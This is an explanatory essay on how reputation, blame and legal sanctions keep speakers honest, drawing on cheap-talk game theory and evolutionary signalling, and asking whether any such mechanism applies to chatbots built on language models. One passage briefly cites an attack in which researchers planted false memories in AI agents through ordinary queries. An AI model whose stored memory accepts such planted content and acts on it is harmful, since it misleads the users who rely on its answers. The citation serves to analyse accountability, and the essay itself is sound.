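# Reputation and sanctions that keep speakers honest, and whether anything does the same for AI models

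## What a sanction is and what kind of speaker a language model is

People who deal with each other repeatedly have reasons besides conscience not to lie. Those who catch a liar can stop trusting, seeing or doing business with them, and a court can send a perjurer to prison. Economists, philosophers and legal scholars study these penalties as reputation and sanction. People now take many everyday questions to chatbots, which are programs that run on large language models and answer in fluent prose. It is not obvious that any of these penalties affect a chatbot.

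Suppose a woman asks how long she has to return a space heater and is told sixty days. The shop allows only fourteen, which she learns at the returns desk on day twenty.

If the answer came from her neighbor, he loses a little of her trust. She will check the next thing he tells her about shops, and she may tell other people on the street what happened. He will keep seeing those people for years. The mistake is unlikely to lead to a court case.

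A shop assistant who lies to a customer may never see her again, so her distrust alone does him almost no harm. But she can complain to his manager, who can reprimand or dismiss him, and the shop may have to refund her either way. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a long proposal for standards on false statements by AI, attributes the limits on lying by companies partly to this arrangement, in which the law can hold the employee personally liable as well as the company.

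Suppose instead that the answer came from the chatbot on the shop's website, which the shop built on another company's model. She can type an angry reply, and she will probably get an apology before she closes the window. The shop may lose a customer and the model's maker may eventually lose some business, but neither of them wrote the answer, and whatever did write it has no job or neighbors to lose. Deb Roy, a professor at MIT, thinks this is true of language models in general. *Words Without Consequence* (Roy, 2026), in a passage reprinted by MIT News, says that the usual penalties for speech assume "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say", and that a language model supplies no such agent. This is a strong claim, and it fits a single chat much better than it fits the shop.

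### Honesty and truthfulness

The story so far doesn't show whether anybody lied. Honesty means saying only what one believes to be true, without trying to mislead, while truthfulness means saying what is in fact true. A neighbor who repeats the shop's old policy, believing it is still current, is honest but mistaken. A shop assistant who believes the limit is fourteen days but says sixty to close the sale is dishonest, even if head office changed the limit to sixty that morning without telling him.

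Evans and colleagues write the distinction as a set of conditionals, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the speaker states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the speaker states S, then the speaker believes S.
- Undeluded: if the speaker believes S, then S is true.

Anyone who is both honest and undeluded is truthful. Evans and colleagues note that a system with no beliefs that never states anything is trivially all three. So a sanction that penalizes only false statements can leave listeners with fewer statements instead of better ones.

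Their formula for honesty is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. An assistant who says "most of what we sell has sixty days", knowing that heaters are an exception, believes what he says but is trying to mislead. He is dishonest on the wider definition, but Evans and colleagues cover such cases separately, under "broad truthfulness".

A speaker can be honest only if it takes something to be true, and philosophers dispute whether a language model does. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to the models of the day. This was one reason they proposed judging a model's statements against the world rather than against its beliefs. Marks and Tegmark have since found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether an input statement was true. Pushing the activity along those directions made the models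 treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Williams and Bayne (2024) cite these experiments in *Chatting with Bots*, a philosophical paper on whether chatbots can assert anything, and call such states at least somewhat belief-like. It therefore seems meaningful to accuse a model of stating something it internally represented as false, though the accusation is less clear than it would be against a person.

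### Sanctions, conscience and reputation

A sanction is a penalty that others impose on a speaker because of what the speaker said. Loss of trust is the easiest sanction to impose, because a listener can give less weight to what the speaker says next without coordinating with anyone else.

Blame and exclusion take more effort, since somebody has to complain, pass the story on or stop sending invitations. *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham, 2023) describes the social norm on assertion as a rule that people embrace and enforce, "however mildly or strongly". Blame also depends on whom the speaker told. On Löhr's account in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a speaker who tells a friend that the sun is shining owes that friend in particular an apology or an excuse if it is not. The woman with the heater likewise has a complaint against the neighbor that the rest of the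 street does not have, even if they also think less of him.

Legal penalties require a state to enforce them. Laws against defamation, perjury and fraud impose fines, damages or prison for some false statements, but not for most. Whether a speaker is held liable or blamed often depends on whether he meant to deceive. But listeners can rarely tell what a speaker believed. They hear the statement and later learn the fact, so they sometimes punish honest mistakes as if they were lies. Excuses exist partly to correct for this. The neighbor can explain that he remembered the old policy, and the first time it happens she will probably believe him.

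Conscience is not a sanction, because it needs no onlooker. A neighbor who would feel bad about lying feels bad whether or not the woman ever tries to return the heater. If a speaker is certain that nobody will ever find out, the prospect of a sanction disappears but conscience remains. In daily life the two occur together, so we can't tell from a shop assistant's honest answer whether he dislikes lying or fears the manager.

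Reputation is what others expect of a speaker, given a record of past conduct. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026), a paper on reputation systems for AI agents, describes reputation as both a source of information and a means of punishment. On eBay, feedback from past buyers lets a stranger estimate whether a seller will deliver, and sellers with good records can charge more. On Uber, a low rating may put off the next passenger, and a driver whose rating falls below the company's threshold can lose access to the platform.

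Information about a speaker's errors can be useful without punishing the speaker. A commuter who learns that the station clock runs five minutes slow can allow for the error, but this has no effect on the clock. In the same way, a record of a chatbot's errors could help people decide when to believe it without disciplining anything.

### Tracking, sensitivity and loss

A bad record must meet three conditions to act as a sanction. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set out these conditions in *AI assertion* and use them to argue that entities that can't be sanctioned are unable to make assertions.

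- Tracking: listeners keep a record of the speaker's credibility.
- Sensitivity: the speaker responds to the fact that they keep it.
- Loss: a bad record is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn use an example, quoted by Williams and Bayne, to show why loss belongs on the list. A thermometer has a feedback button that people press whenever a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People are tracking its errors and the device responds to their tracking, but it would be odd to say that anybody had punished it, because nothing has gone badly for it. Butlin and Viebahn do not offer a full theory of what it takes for something to go badly for a system, but they suggest that the system would probably have to be conscious or care about some property of itself or its surroundings.

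The conditions can fail among people too. A souvenir seller whose customers never come back faces no tracking. A tenant about to emigrate can lie to his neighbors without being sanctioned for it later, because his bad record won't follow him. Small children fail to meet more than one of the conditions. Williams and Bayne observe that toddlers are not sensitive to their reputation in the way adults are, and that losing credibility is not bad for them in any robust sense. Even so, adults correct toddlers, and correcting them often works.

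Hu and colleagues use a finer division, into eight preconditions. Several are parts of tracking: the speaker must keep a persistent identity, somebody must observe the conduct and remember it, and past conduct must predict future conduct. Another, that a new identity must be hard to get, concerns loss, since a trader who can easily take a new name loses little when the old one gets a bad reputation. What they call sanction sensitivity covers both whether the speaker responds to a sanction and whether the sanction hurts the speaker, and the thermometer example is a good reason to keep the two separate.

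With small changes, the conditions also apply to legal sanctions. A court has to learn of the statement, the speaker has to take a possible penalty into account, and the penalty has to hurt the speaker.

### How developers train and deploy a language model

A language model is a network of simple processing units. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights.

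In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting how a text continues, using an immense body of text from every sort of writer, including careless and dishonest ones. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the resulting network to an actor or author who can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users meet.

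Post-training then shapes that assistant. The developer may train the model further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's outputs receives a score. The scores may reflect human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics or code, come from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. When developers speak of rewarding and penalizing the model, they mean changing its weights so that some outputs become more likely and others less likely. Whether this has anything in common with punishing a person is a separate question.

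Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed, whatever happens in its conversations. Within one conversation the model takes in the text so far, so a customer who writes "that's wrong, I checked" may get a better answer a line later. When the conversation ends, the correction is lost unless the product keeps notes and copies them into later chats. Hu and colleagues point out that operators can wipe or rewrite such notes. Outsiders can tamper with them too. In one attack that Hu and colleagues cite, researchers planted false memories using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2 percent.

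In one of Löhr's invented dialogues, an assistant gives the wrong time for a film, the user complains, and the assistant promises to be more careful about the time in future. A person's promise would give the user some reason to expect more care, but when a model's weights are fixed, the reprimand and the promise change nothing after the chat closes unless the product stores a note or the developer later uses the conversation in training.

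The same weights also serve many people at once, millions for a popular model. The woman's complaint in her chat has no effect on a customer asking about heaters in another chat at the same moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these systems can give inconsistent outputs even to identical questions, so that customer may not get the same answer she did. A single false "sixty days" is therefore weak evidence about what the model usually tells people.

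Few users deal with a bare model. The same survey distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. A deployer is the business or person that puts a developer's model before users, and it need not be the company that trained the model. As the deployer, the shop writes the chatbot's standing instructions and decides which documents the chatbot can consult, including the page on returns. Such instructions can greatly affect a model's output. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that assigning a model a persona, without changing its weights, can make its output up to six times as toxic.

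After a release, developers also keep gathering feedback, training the model further and putting out new weights, sometimes under the old name and without notice. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights released under a name, until another set replaces it.

### Candidates for the speaker

So when the words "sixty days" appear on the customer's screen, there are at least four things that one could call the speaker.

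| Candidate | In the heater case | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One chat | The conversation in which the answer appeared | Until the customer closes it, apart from logs and stored notes |
| A model version | The set of weights that produced the answer | Until the developer withdraws or replaces it |
| A brand | The name under which the developer sells one version after another | As long as the developer keeps the name |
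| A deployer | The shop | As long as the shop trades |

Philosophers who ask what an AI system's self might be list somewhat different options. *The Artificial Self* includes the instance, the model and the persona, and *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes a similar division in research on whether AI systems could have welfare. A persona is the character that the model enacts, and it can in principle outlast a chat or even a model version. Companies are not among those options, and need not be for questions about selves, but the table includes them because they have customers and money to lose.

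The candidates overlap. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most of the products ran on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the shop's chatbot and its competitor's may well share weights. A single named agent can also conceal several models that pass work to one another.

Whether a statement was honest can even depend on who counts as the speaker. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who tells the public something that she believes but other staff know is false. One might say that the company lied and she did not. The heater could be a similar case. Suppose the chatbot took "sixty days" from an old returns page that the manager knew was out of date but left up because it helped sales. The answer was a mistake if the speaker is the model, but a lie if the speaker is the shop.

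## How repeated dealings make telling the truth pay

A shop assistant on commission would like to say "sixty days" whether or not it is true, so a customer who knows about the commission has good reason to ignore him, even when he is right. Economists call his words cheap talk because he loses nothing by saying them, they bind nobody (assuming the shop need not honor them), and the customer can't verify them at the counter.

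How much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from hers and on whether they will deal with each other again.

### A single conversation

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a single exchange, in which an informed speaker sends a message and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. Jiang (2025) goes through a simple case in *Module 4*, a set of university lecture notes. In it, a regional manager knows how much investment suits her region, a number m that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Head office hears her report and chooses an amount y. It wants y to equal m, while she wants a little more, m + b, where b is her bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between y and the amount it wanted.

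When b = 1/10, a manager whose region needs 0.5 wants 0.6. If head office believed exact reports, she would report 0.6 and get it. Head office would expect this and subtract 0.1, and she would then add 0.2. Because each side would keep adjusting to the other in this way, no exact report is credible.

Head office can believe a manager's report if it is vague enough. Suppose she says only that her region's need is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". Head office then picks the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A manager whose region needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so either word suits her equally well. If her region needs less than 0.3, she does better by saying "low", and if it needs more, by saying "high". She never gains by lying, so head office can believe her. "High" covers more than twice as wide a range as "low" because the manager's bias is upward, and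 a claim that suits her has to be vaguer to be credible.

She can't do better with three words. The general formula for the cutoffs between words is

a_i = a_1·i + 2i(i − 1)b,

and the last cutoff has to equal 1. With two words this gives 2a_1 + 4b = 1, so a_1 = 0.3. With three it gives 3a_1 + 12b = 1, and at b = 1/10 the first cutoff would have to be negative. Once b reaches 1/4, even two words are too many, and the manager's report conveys nothing.

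This hurts the manager too. Without a report, head office would choose 0.5 every time, and its average loss would be about 0.083. When she reports "low" or "high", that loss falls to 0.031. Her average loss is always 0.01 higher than head office's, so it is 0.041 with the two-word report. It would be 0.01 if head office could trust her to be exact. She would willingly promise to be exact, but in a single conversation that promise is also cheap talk.

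The limit of 1/4 applies to a single message. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that a longer exchange can leave both sides better off when the bias is between 1/8 and about 0.35. But every cheap talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's messages have nothing to do with the truth and the listener ignores them (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). This is an equilibrium because neither side could do better by changing alone.

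In the simplest version of the game, babbling is the only possible outcome if the speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth is. The assistant with one heater to sell is roughly in this position. An assistant who has two heaters and earns the same commission on each can credibly say which is better. In a similar example of Wolitzky's, such a comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

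### What a lie costs when there is a next time

Now suppose that the speaker and the listener will keep talking. A believed lie gains the speaker g today, but when it comes out the listener stops trusting him, which costs him L in every later round. How heavily those later losses weigh depends on his discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round's payoff counts against this round's. The losses add up to dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which comes to dL/(1 − d). Honesty therefore pays when

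g ≤ dL/(1 − d), or equivalently d ≥ g/(g + L).

Suppose a lie gains the speaker g = 3 once and loses them L = 1 in every later round. Telling the truth is then at least as good for the speaker as lying only if the discount factor d is at least 0.75. The quantity d/(1 − d) is in effect the number of later rounds the speaker counts on. At d = 0.75 it is three, so the later losses add up to 3 and cancel the gain.

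A patient person can still have a low discount factor if the relationship might end soon. A neighbor who doesn't mind waiting, but who thinks each conversation has a one-in-four chance of being the last, has a discount factor of 0.75.

*Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) uses an example with the same threshold. A construction firm proposes one project after another, each to a new mayor who serves a single term. One project in three is good for the city, and only the firm knows which. A mayor gains 1 by approving a good project and loses 1 by approving a bad one, while the firm gains 1 from any approval. If there were only one project, the firm would recommend it whether or not it was good. The mayor would therefore ignore the recommendation and reject the project, because it is more likely to be bad than good.

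Honesty can be in the firm's interest when it faces a long line of mayors, each of whom can look up what the firm said before and how the projects turned out. A lie about a bad project gains the firm 1 now but loses it an average of 1/3 in each later term, because an honest firm would have a good project to propose one time in three. The gain is again three times the loss per term, so d must be at least 0.75.

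Patience makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. Babbling is still an equilibrium when the game repeats, because if mayors ignore the firm from the start, it has no trust to protect. A firm that stays honest when the gain from lying is small may also lie when the gain is large. With d = 0.9 and L = 1, future trust is worth 9, so the firm is better off lying if it gains 10 but not if it gains 5. Still, people seem to weigh present gains against later credibility. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports that leaders in a laboratory experiment passed up potentially profitable advice to stay credible.

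### Missed lies, false alarms and last rounds

The calculation so far assumes that listeners catch every lie. If they catch only a fraction q of lies, the expected future loss shrinks in proportion, and honesty is worthwhile when g ≤ qdL/(1 − d). With g = 3, L = 1 and half of all lies caught, d must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86, which means the speaker must expect at least six later rounds instead of three. The fraction q measures how well listeners track the speaker, and L measures how much a bad record hurts him. The calculation assumes that he responds to both.

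False alarms do more damage. Suppose that listeners also mistake a fraction f of honest statements for lies and never forgive. An honest speaker will then lose their trust sooner or later anyway, so he has less to protect. Lying also makes less difference, since it raises his chance of losing their trust this round from f to q instead of from zero to q. Honesty now pays when

g ≤ d(q − f)L / (1 − d(1 − f)).

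| Share of lies that listeners catch | Share of honest statements they take for lies | Lowest d at which honesty pays (g = 3, L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.75 |
| Half | None | 0.86 |
| Half | 1 in 20 | 0.91 |
| Half | 1 in 10 | 0.97 |
| Half | 1 in 8 | None below 1 |

At a false alarm rate of one in eight, even an extremely patient speaker would do better to lie. A listener who accepts good excuses lowers this rate, f, which gives the speaker more reason to be honest.

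Forgiveness also limits the damage from false accusations, but it weakens the deterrent against lying. If listeners ignore a liar for three rounds and then trust him again, he loses less than 3 in total, so a lie that gains 3 is always worth telling. Ignoring him for four rounds deters that lie only if d is at least about 0.89, even when listeners catch every lie and never accuse anyone wrongly.

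Repeated dealings may not keep a speaker honest if both sides know which conversation will be their last. Suppose they know that they will talk exactly ten times. In the tenth conversation the speaker has no future trust to lose, so he lies if it suits him, and the listener ignores him. He therefore has nothing to lose in the ninth either, because she will ignore him in the tenth whatever he does. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. The argument rarely applies in daily life because most people don't know which conversation will be their last, though a tenant about to emigrate might.

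The argument also requires the listener to be certain of the speaker's motives. If she thinks he might tell the truth even when lying would benefit him, a dishonest speaker has a reason to tell the truth too, at least for a while.

### Building credibility in order to spend it

In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend, who shares her interests and tells her the truth, or an enemy, who wants her to get things wrong. If an enemy lies at the first opportunity, she will find out and stop listening. He may do better to give her true and useful reports while little is at stake, and wait until a single lie would gain him more than the influence he would keep by staying honest. She believes that lie, but he loses his credibility afterward.

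A true report can give the listener good reason to trust the speaker more. Suppose she initially thinks he is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and that an enemy would tell the truth in any given round with probability 1/2. By Bayes' rule, one true report raises her probability that he is a friend from 1/2 to 2/3, a second raises it to 4/5 and a third to 8/9. If she thinks an enemy would certainly tell the truth this time, a true report doesn't change her estimate. A speaker who is always right about things that nobody would bother to lie about therefore earns little credibility. Sobel writes that a person becomes credible by providing "accurate and valuable information".

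A clean record is weak protection against an enemy who tells the truth while he waits for a big enough prize. But the listener does get true reports from him until then, which he wouldn't have given without the prospect of future influence.

An enemy who knows the facts exactly can lie only once, because a false report gives him away. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extended the theory to speakers whose information is imperfect, such as a market guru with inside knowledge. A guru's wrong forecast might be an honest mistake, so investors never become sure that he is misleading them, and he can manipulate prices repeatedly. They concluded that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary in such markets, since reputation alone may not keep announcements honest.

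In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) calculated how a patient institution would manage its reputation from one announcement to the next. In one example, a health agency wants people to take precautions all the time, while the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. The public thinks the agency may be committed to a fixed and mostly honest policy. When the agency's reputation is very high, it issues a false warning whenever the risk is low, and the public still believes it. When its reputation is lower, it sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, and in nearly all the calculations, the better its reputation, the less likely it is to tell the truth.

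This seems to contradict the simple inequality, in which a speaker with more trust to lose has more reason to be honest. The difference arises partly because the inequality assumes a lie destroys all trust. In Mathevet and colleagues' calculations, even the mostly honest policy can include some false warnings. A false warning from a well-regarded agency may therefore damage its reputation only slightly, while further honesty would hardly improve it. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as possible cases, but call this evidence anecdotal.

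### Customers who each come only once

A shop deals with thousands of people, many of whom it will never see again. None of them will refuse a good bargain today just to punish it for past dishonesty. But customers who can see that it has cheated people will be wary of it for their own sake, and their caution punishes the shop even if that isn't their aim.

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, studied a long-lived firm. Each period the firm privately learns whether high quality will be cheap or expensive to supply, announces what it intends to supply, and then supplies whatever it likes. Customers see the announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past, but nothing else about its history. They think there is some chance that the firm is an honest type, which keeps its word whenever it can.

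In one of their examples, high quality is cheap to produce half the time. A firm with a reputation for always supplying it would gain 1 in the cheap periods and lose 1 in the expensive ones, averaging zero. A firm with a reputation for keeping its word could announce low quality in the expensive periods, sell nothing, and average 0.5. A reputation for honesty is worth more here than a reputation for quality because it lets the firm stop supplying high quality when it is expensive without misleading anyone.

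A patient firm can almost always secure that higher payoff, according to Fudenberg and colleagues. Customers fail to act on an announcement only if they think there is a good chance that the firm is an opportunist about to break its word. Each time the firm keeps its word instead, they have to think it more likely that the firm is honest. This can happen only a limited number of times before they start believing the firm.

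The proof requires that each course of action is sometimes impossible. An honest firm will then announce every option at some point, so no announcement by itself shows that a firm is dishonest. The firm must also usually know in advance what it will be able to do, or it will break promises it meant to keep. Lincoln Electric, for example, promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses at newly acquired foreign operations then wiped out the surplus. The result still holds when there are some accidents of this kind, and when there are errors in what customers hear about past conduct.

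These reputations are for carrying out stated intentions, which is only part of honesty. Fudenberg and colleagues chose intentions rather than facts partly because facts can be hard to check afterwards. They also point out that a reputation for reporting facts may not help the firm, since customers could believe everything it told them about its costs and still expect poor quality. A reputation for carrying out stated intentions could apply to "sixty days" if the shop itself says it, because the shop decides whether to honor it and a customer can tell whether it did.

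*Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) also takes conscience into account. A patient adviser gains 1 whenever a listener does what he wants, but loses c, a psychological "lying cost", each time his recommendation is false. Each listener sees the complete record of what he recommended and what turned out to be true.

Suppose that one case in three is good, as with the construction firm, and that c is less than 1, so a lie is still tempting if it will be believed. If listeners know exactly what c is, the adviser can average at most 1/3, which is what he would earn by always telling the truth. If they don't know c, an adviser with few scruples can earn more by passing for a more scrupulous one. Suppose the most scrupulous adviser that listeners consider possible has a c just below 1. Then an adviser who doesn't mind lying at all can average nearly 2/3, and one whose c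 is 1/2 can average nearly 1/2.

This has a limit. If some advisers would never lie, whatever they stood to gain, other advisers who would lose more by lying than they gain can do well by copying them. In a version of Pei's game where advisers can only make recommendations, with no side messages, unscrupulous advisers then find it harder to lie while still passing for honest ones. Pei calls the main result "a proof of concept rather than a general lesson" because it covers a special class of games.

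### Full records and summaries

A more detailed record can make a reputation for honesty less worth building. Fudenberg and colleagues extended their model to let customers see everything the firm had ever announced and done, instead of only whether it kept its word. An opportunistic firm then had to announce what an honest firm would announce, even when that didn't suit it. In their example, its payoff could end up at 1.75 per period, against at least 1.8 if it could have committed itself in advance.

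Best and Quigley found a different drawback of full records. The construction firm in the earlier example might want to recommend every good project and half of the bad ones. A mayor who knew this would still be willing to follow its advice, because half of the projects it recommended would be good. The firm would then win approval for two projects in three instead of one in three.

With a complete public record, the firm can't gain by lying about some of its bad projects. It will sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth about them only if both are equally profitable, so each lie has to bring a later loss that cancels the gain. A firm that happened to tell the truth every time would therefore do just as well, with an average payoff of 1/3. The later losses come through what Best and Quigley call trust cycles, in which mayors ignore the firm for a while after a lie and the city also misses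 some good projects.

One proposed device removes the need for punishment. Before each report, the firm privately looks at a coin under a cup, and it lies about a bad project only when the coin shows heads. After the mayor has decided, everyone sees the coin. Later mayors can check that the firm lied exactly as often as they expected, so they have no reason to stop listening.

In the later, published version of the work, *Persuasion for the long run*, the punishments become unnecessary if buyers see only coarse statistics about a speaker's past accuracy, as they often do online. eBay, for instance, has grouped sellers into bands according to their feedback over a fixed period. A seller can keep his band after one bad sale, and over a long enough period honest mistakes average out, so an honest seller is unlikely to lose his standing by accident. The result also depends on buyers not knowing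 how far into the period a seller is, because an impatient seller does most of his lying early on, and buyers who knew he was at that stage would stop trusting him.

But this is mostly better for the speaker. If the construction firm recommends half of the bad projects, the mayors who follow its advice gain nothing on average, whereas honest advice would have been worth 1/3 to each of them. Whether a summary protects an honest speaker from false alarms or lets a partly dishonest one continue uninterrupted depends on how the site sets its bands and what buyers will tolerate.

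### Threats that both sides would rather drop

Suppose the neighbor lies to the woman with the heater, she finds out, and she decides never to believe him again. After a few weeks, she has lost a useful source of local information and he has lost a listener. He apologizes, and they would both be better off if she accepted. But if he could foresee this, he would expect to lose her trust for only a few weeks, so the threat of losing it for good would do little to keep him honest.

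Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an adviser and a decision maker who deal with each other indefinitely. They compare the decision maker to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again. If the threat of permanent distrust is credible and both sides are patient, the decision maker can get her best outcome, in which she learns the whole truth and uses it as she likes. If the two can renegotiate, neither that outcome nor anything close to it is stable.

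Only a compromise survives. The adviser may tell the truth while the decision maker sometimes chooses what he prefers, or he may exaggerate while she knowingly acts as if she believed him. A customer who wants honest advice from the same dealer for years may have to pay slightly too much, or sometimes buy something that doesn't quite suit her. Punishments are still possible, but they must mainly hurt the adviser. For example, he may keep telling the truth while the decision maker, for a time, sometimes uses it to choose the action he likes least.

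Kivinen and Kuzmics unrealistically assume that each side can see the other's whole strategy after every round, but they argue that the results essentially hold if both see only what was true, what the adviser said and what the decision maker did. The problem of the two sides settling privately is also specific to long relationships between two parties. A shop can't settle with customers it hasn't met yet, and one customer's forgiveness can't restore the trust of the rest.

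### When a speaker hides the truth to look honest

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that a speaker who cares more about future trust can have less reason to be honest, contrary to the simple inequality. For example, a financial adviser might want only what is best for her client and have information about a stock that is right three times in four. Her client thinks she is equally likely to want what is best for him or to be trying to sell stock that her firm owns, in which case she would say "buy" whatever she knew.

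Suppose a client thinks his adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased. If she says "buy" and the stock does badly, Bayes' rule lowers his estimate of the probability that she is honest from 50 percent to 20 percent. If the stock does well, the estimate still falls, to 43 percent, because every biased adviser says "buy" and only some honest ones do. If she says "don't buy", he becomes certain that she is honest, however the stock performs.

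An honest adviser with good news about the stock therefore has to choose between helping her client today and having him listen to her tomorrow. If tomorrow matters enough, she will mislead him by saying "don't buy" so that she can give him good advice later. He can work this out too, so he stops learning anything from "don't buy". Morris proves that when the later decision is important enough compared with the present one, the adviser conveys no information in the first round. Morris's main example is a social scientist who is not racist, has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism, and recommends it anyway so that policy makers will keep taking her advice.

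The adviser is penalized for sending a message that biased people tend to send, whether or not it is a lie. This problem depends on her information being uncertain and on her having no way to prove what she knew. If she always knew the truth, her client could treat any wrong statement as a sign of bias, and concern for her reputation could keep her honest. The same would be true if she could show him afterwards what she had known. An adviser who also disliked lying for its own sake would be more likely to give him the good news.

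Even with this distortion, the client may gain from keeping track of his adviser's record. Doing so can make a biased adviser give less biased advice, and it helps the client learn whether his adviser is biased. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from losing honest advice. The advice is certain to convey no information only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones, which is also when losing that information does the least harm.

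## Vigilant listeners, gossip and the punishment of liars

Economic models of advice assume that some people talk and others listen. Biologists and philosophers have asked how this could have lasted when lying often benefits the speaker. Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, set out what the speaker and the listener each gain or lose in a single exchange.

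| | Listener believes | Listener doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker tells the truth | Both gain | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |
| Speaker misleads | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |

A speaker gains by being believed, whether or not what she says is true. If listeners believed everything, speakers would mislead them whenever a false message worked better than a true one, and if they believed nothing, speakers would presumably stop talking to them. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that God had given people two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. Without God to maintain it, this arrangement looks fragile, since anyone born without the disposition to speak the truth could exploit everyone disposed to believe.

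Sperber points out that speakers usually look for a message that will have the effect they want, rather than setting out to lie, and often a true one works best. So listeners can gain from listening, as long as they don't believe too many false messages.

### Why words can be both cheap and honest

Some animal signals stay honest because they are hard to produce. On the usual account, a peacock's tail takes so much energy to grow and carry that only a healthy male can have a large one, so a peahen can rely on it to judge his condition. Effort doesn't keep words honest in this way, because a shop assistant can say "sixty" as easily as "fourteen".

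In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed that an honest signal can be harmless to its sender as long as a dishonest one would do the sender serious harm. In their simplest model, an animal loses nothing by sending a signal that matches its true quality, and dies if it exaggerates.

A milder penalty can also keep birds honest. Suppose a sparrow gains 1 for each point of strength that other birds credit it with, and loses 2 to their attacks for each point it exaggerates. A sparrow of strength 5 that displays a 7 gains an extra 2 but loses 4, so it does best to display a 5 and lose nothing. A biologist who measured only the losses of honest birds would find none, and might wrongly conclude that nothing was keeping them honest.

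Male sparrows have black bibs that indicate how well they fight. A large bib takes little energy to grow, but other birds attack males whose bibs exaggerate their fighting ability. Lachmann and colleagues call this example somewhat contentious, but use it to explain why sparrows, unlike peacocks, can do without a signal that is hard to produce. A sparrow that doubts another's bib can test it by coming closer or starting a fight. But a peahen is judging a male's genes, and their quality shows only in the health of her offspring, when it is too late for her to do anything about a false signal.

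Punishment by listeners also suits language because listeners can penalize a whole sentence rather than single words. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man asking a relative for food with six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If each word took a fixed effort to produce, as a peacock's feathers do, "two" would have to take enough effort to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two. It would then take too much effort for anyone who wanted two apples. A relative who punishes greedy requests can penalize the request for two goats and not the one for two apples.

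Their other example is a used-car dealer selling a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. If he says 30 and the buyer finds out, she may sue him, hit him or tell everyone she knows. If he says 10, she probably won't mind, though that is just as false. People punish the false statements that hurt them, so these sanctions give speakers little reason to avoid falsehoods that are harmless or that please the listener.

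Punishment also fails to keep speakers honest in some dealings where honesty would matter. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to fall back on costly signals when they will meet only once, when nobody can check the claim, or when a liar would gain more from the lie than the punishment would take away. They leave open why anybody would bother to punish liars, though a listener who merely stops believing a liar does so for her own sake.

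### Checks on the speaker and checks on the message

Listeners who become careful only after being deceived will be deceived fairly often. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding this. They use "epistemic vigilance" to mean the ways listeners check speakers and messages before believing them. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but keep half an eye on where they are going, and pay closer attention when someone looks drunk or angry.

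Some checks concern the source. A listener needs the speaker to be competent, meaning he knows what he is talking about, and benevolent, meaning he intends to share what he knows. Both can vary by topic and occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Likewise, the woman with the space heater might believe her neighbor about the shop's returns policy unless his brother owns the shop.

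Listeners can also check the content of what they are told. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. Almost nobody qualifies as a doctor by that age, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your earlier belief. Sperber and colleagues argue that this check takes little extra effort, because you have already called the relevant beliefs to mind to understand what Lucy meant. But it works only if you know something relevant, so a customer who doesn't know what returns policies are usually like won't find "sixty days" suspicious.

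A speaker who expects to be doubted can offer reasons, which the listener can judge without trusting him. Sperber observes that even a notorious liar could convince people of a mathematical truth by giving them a clear proof.

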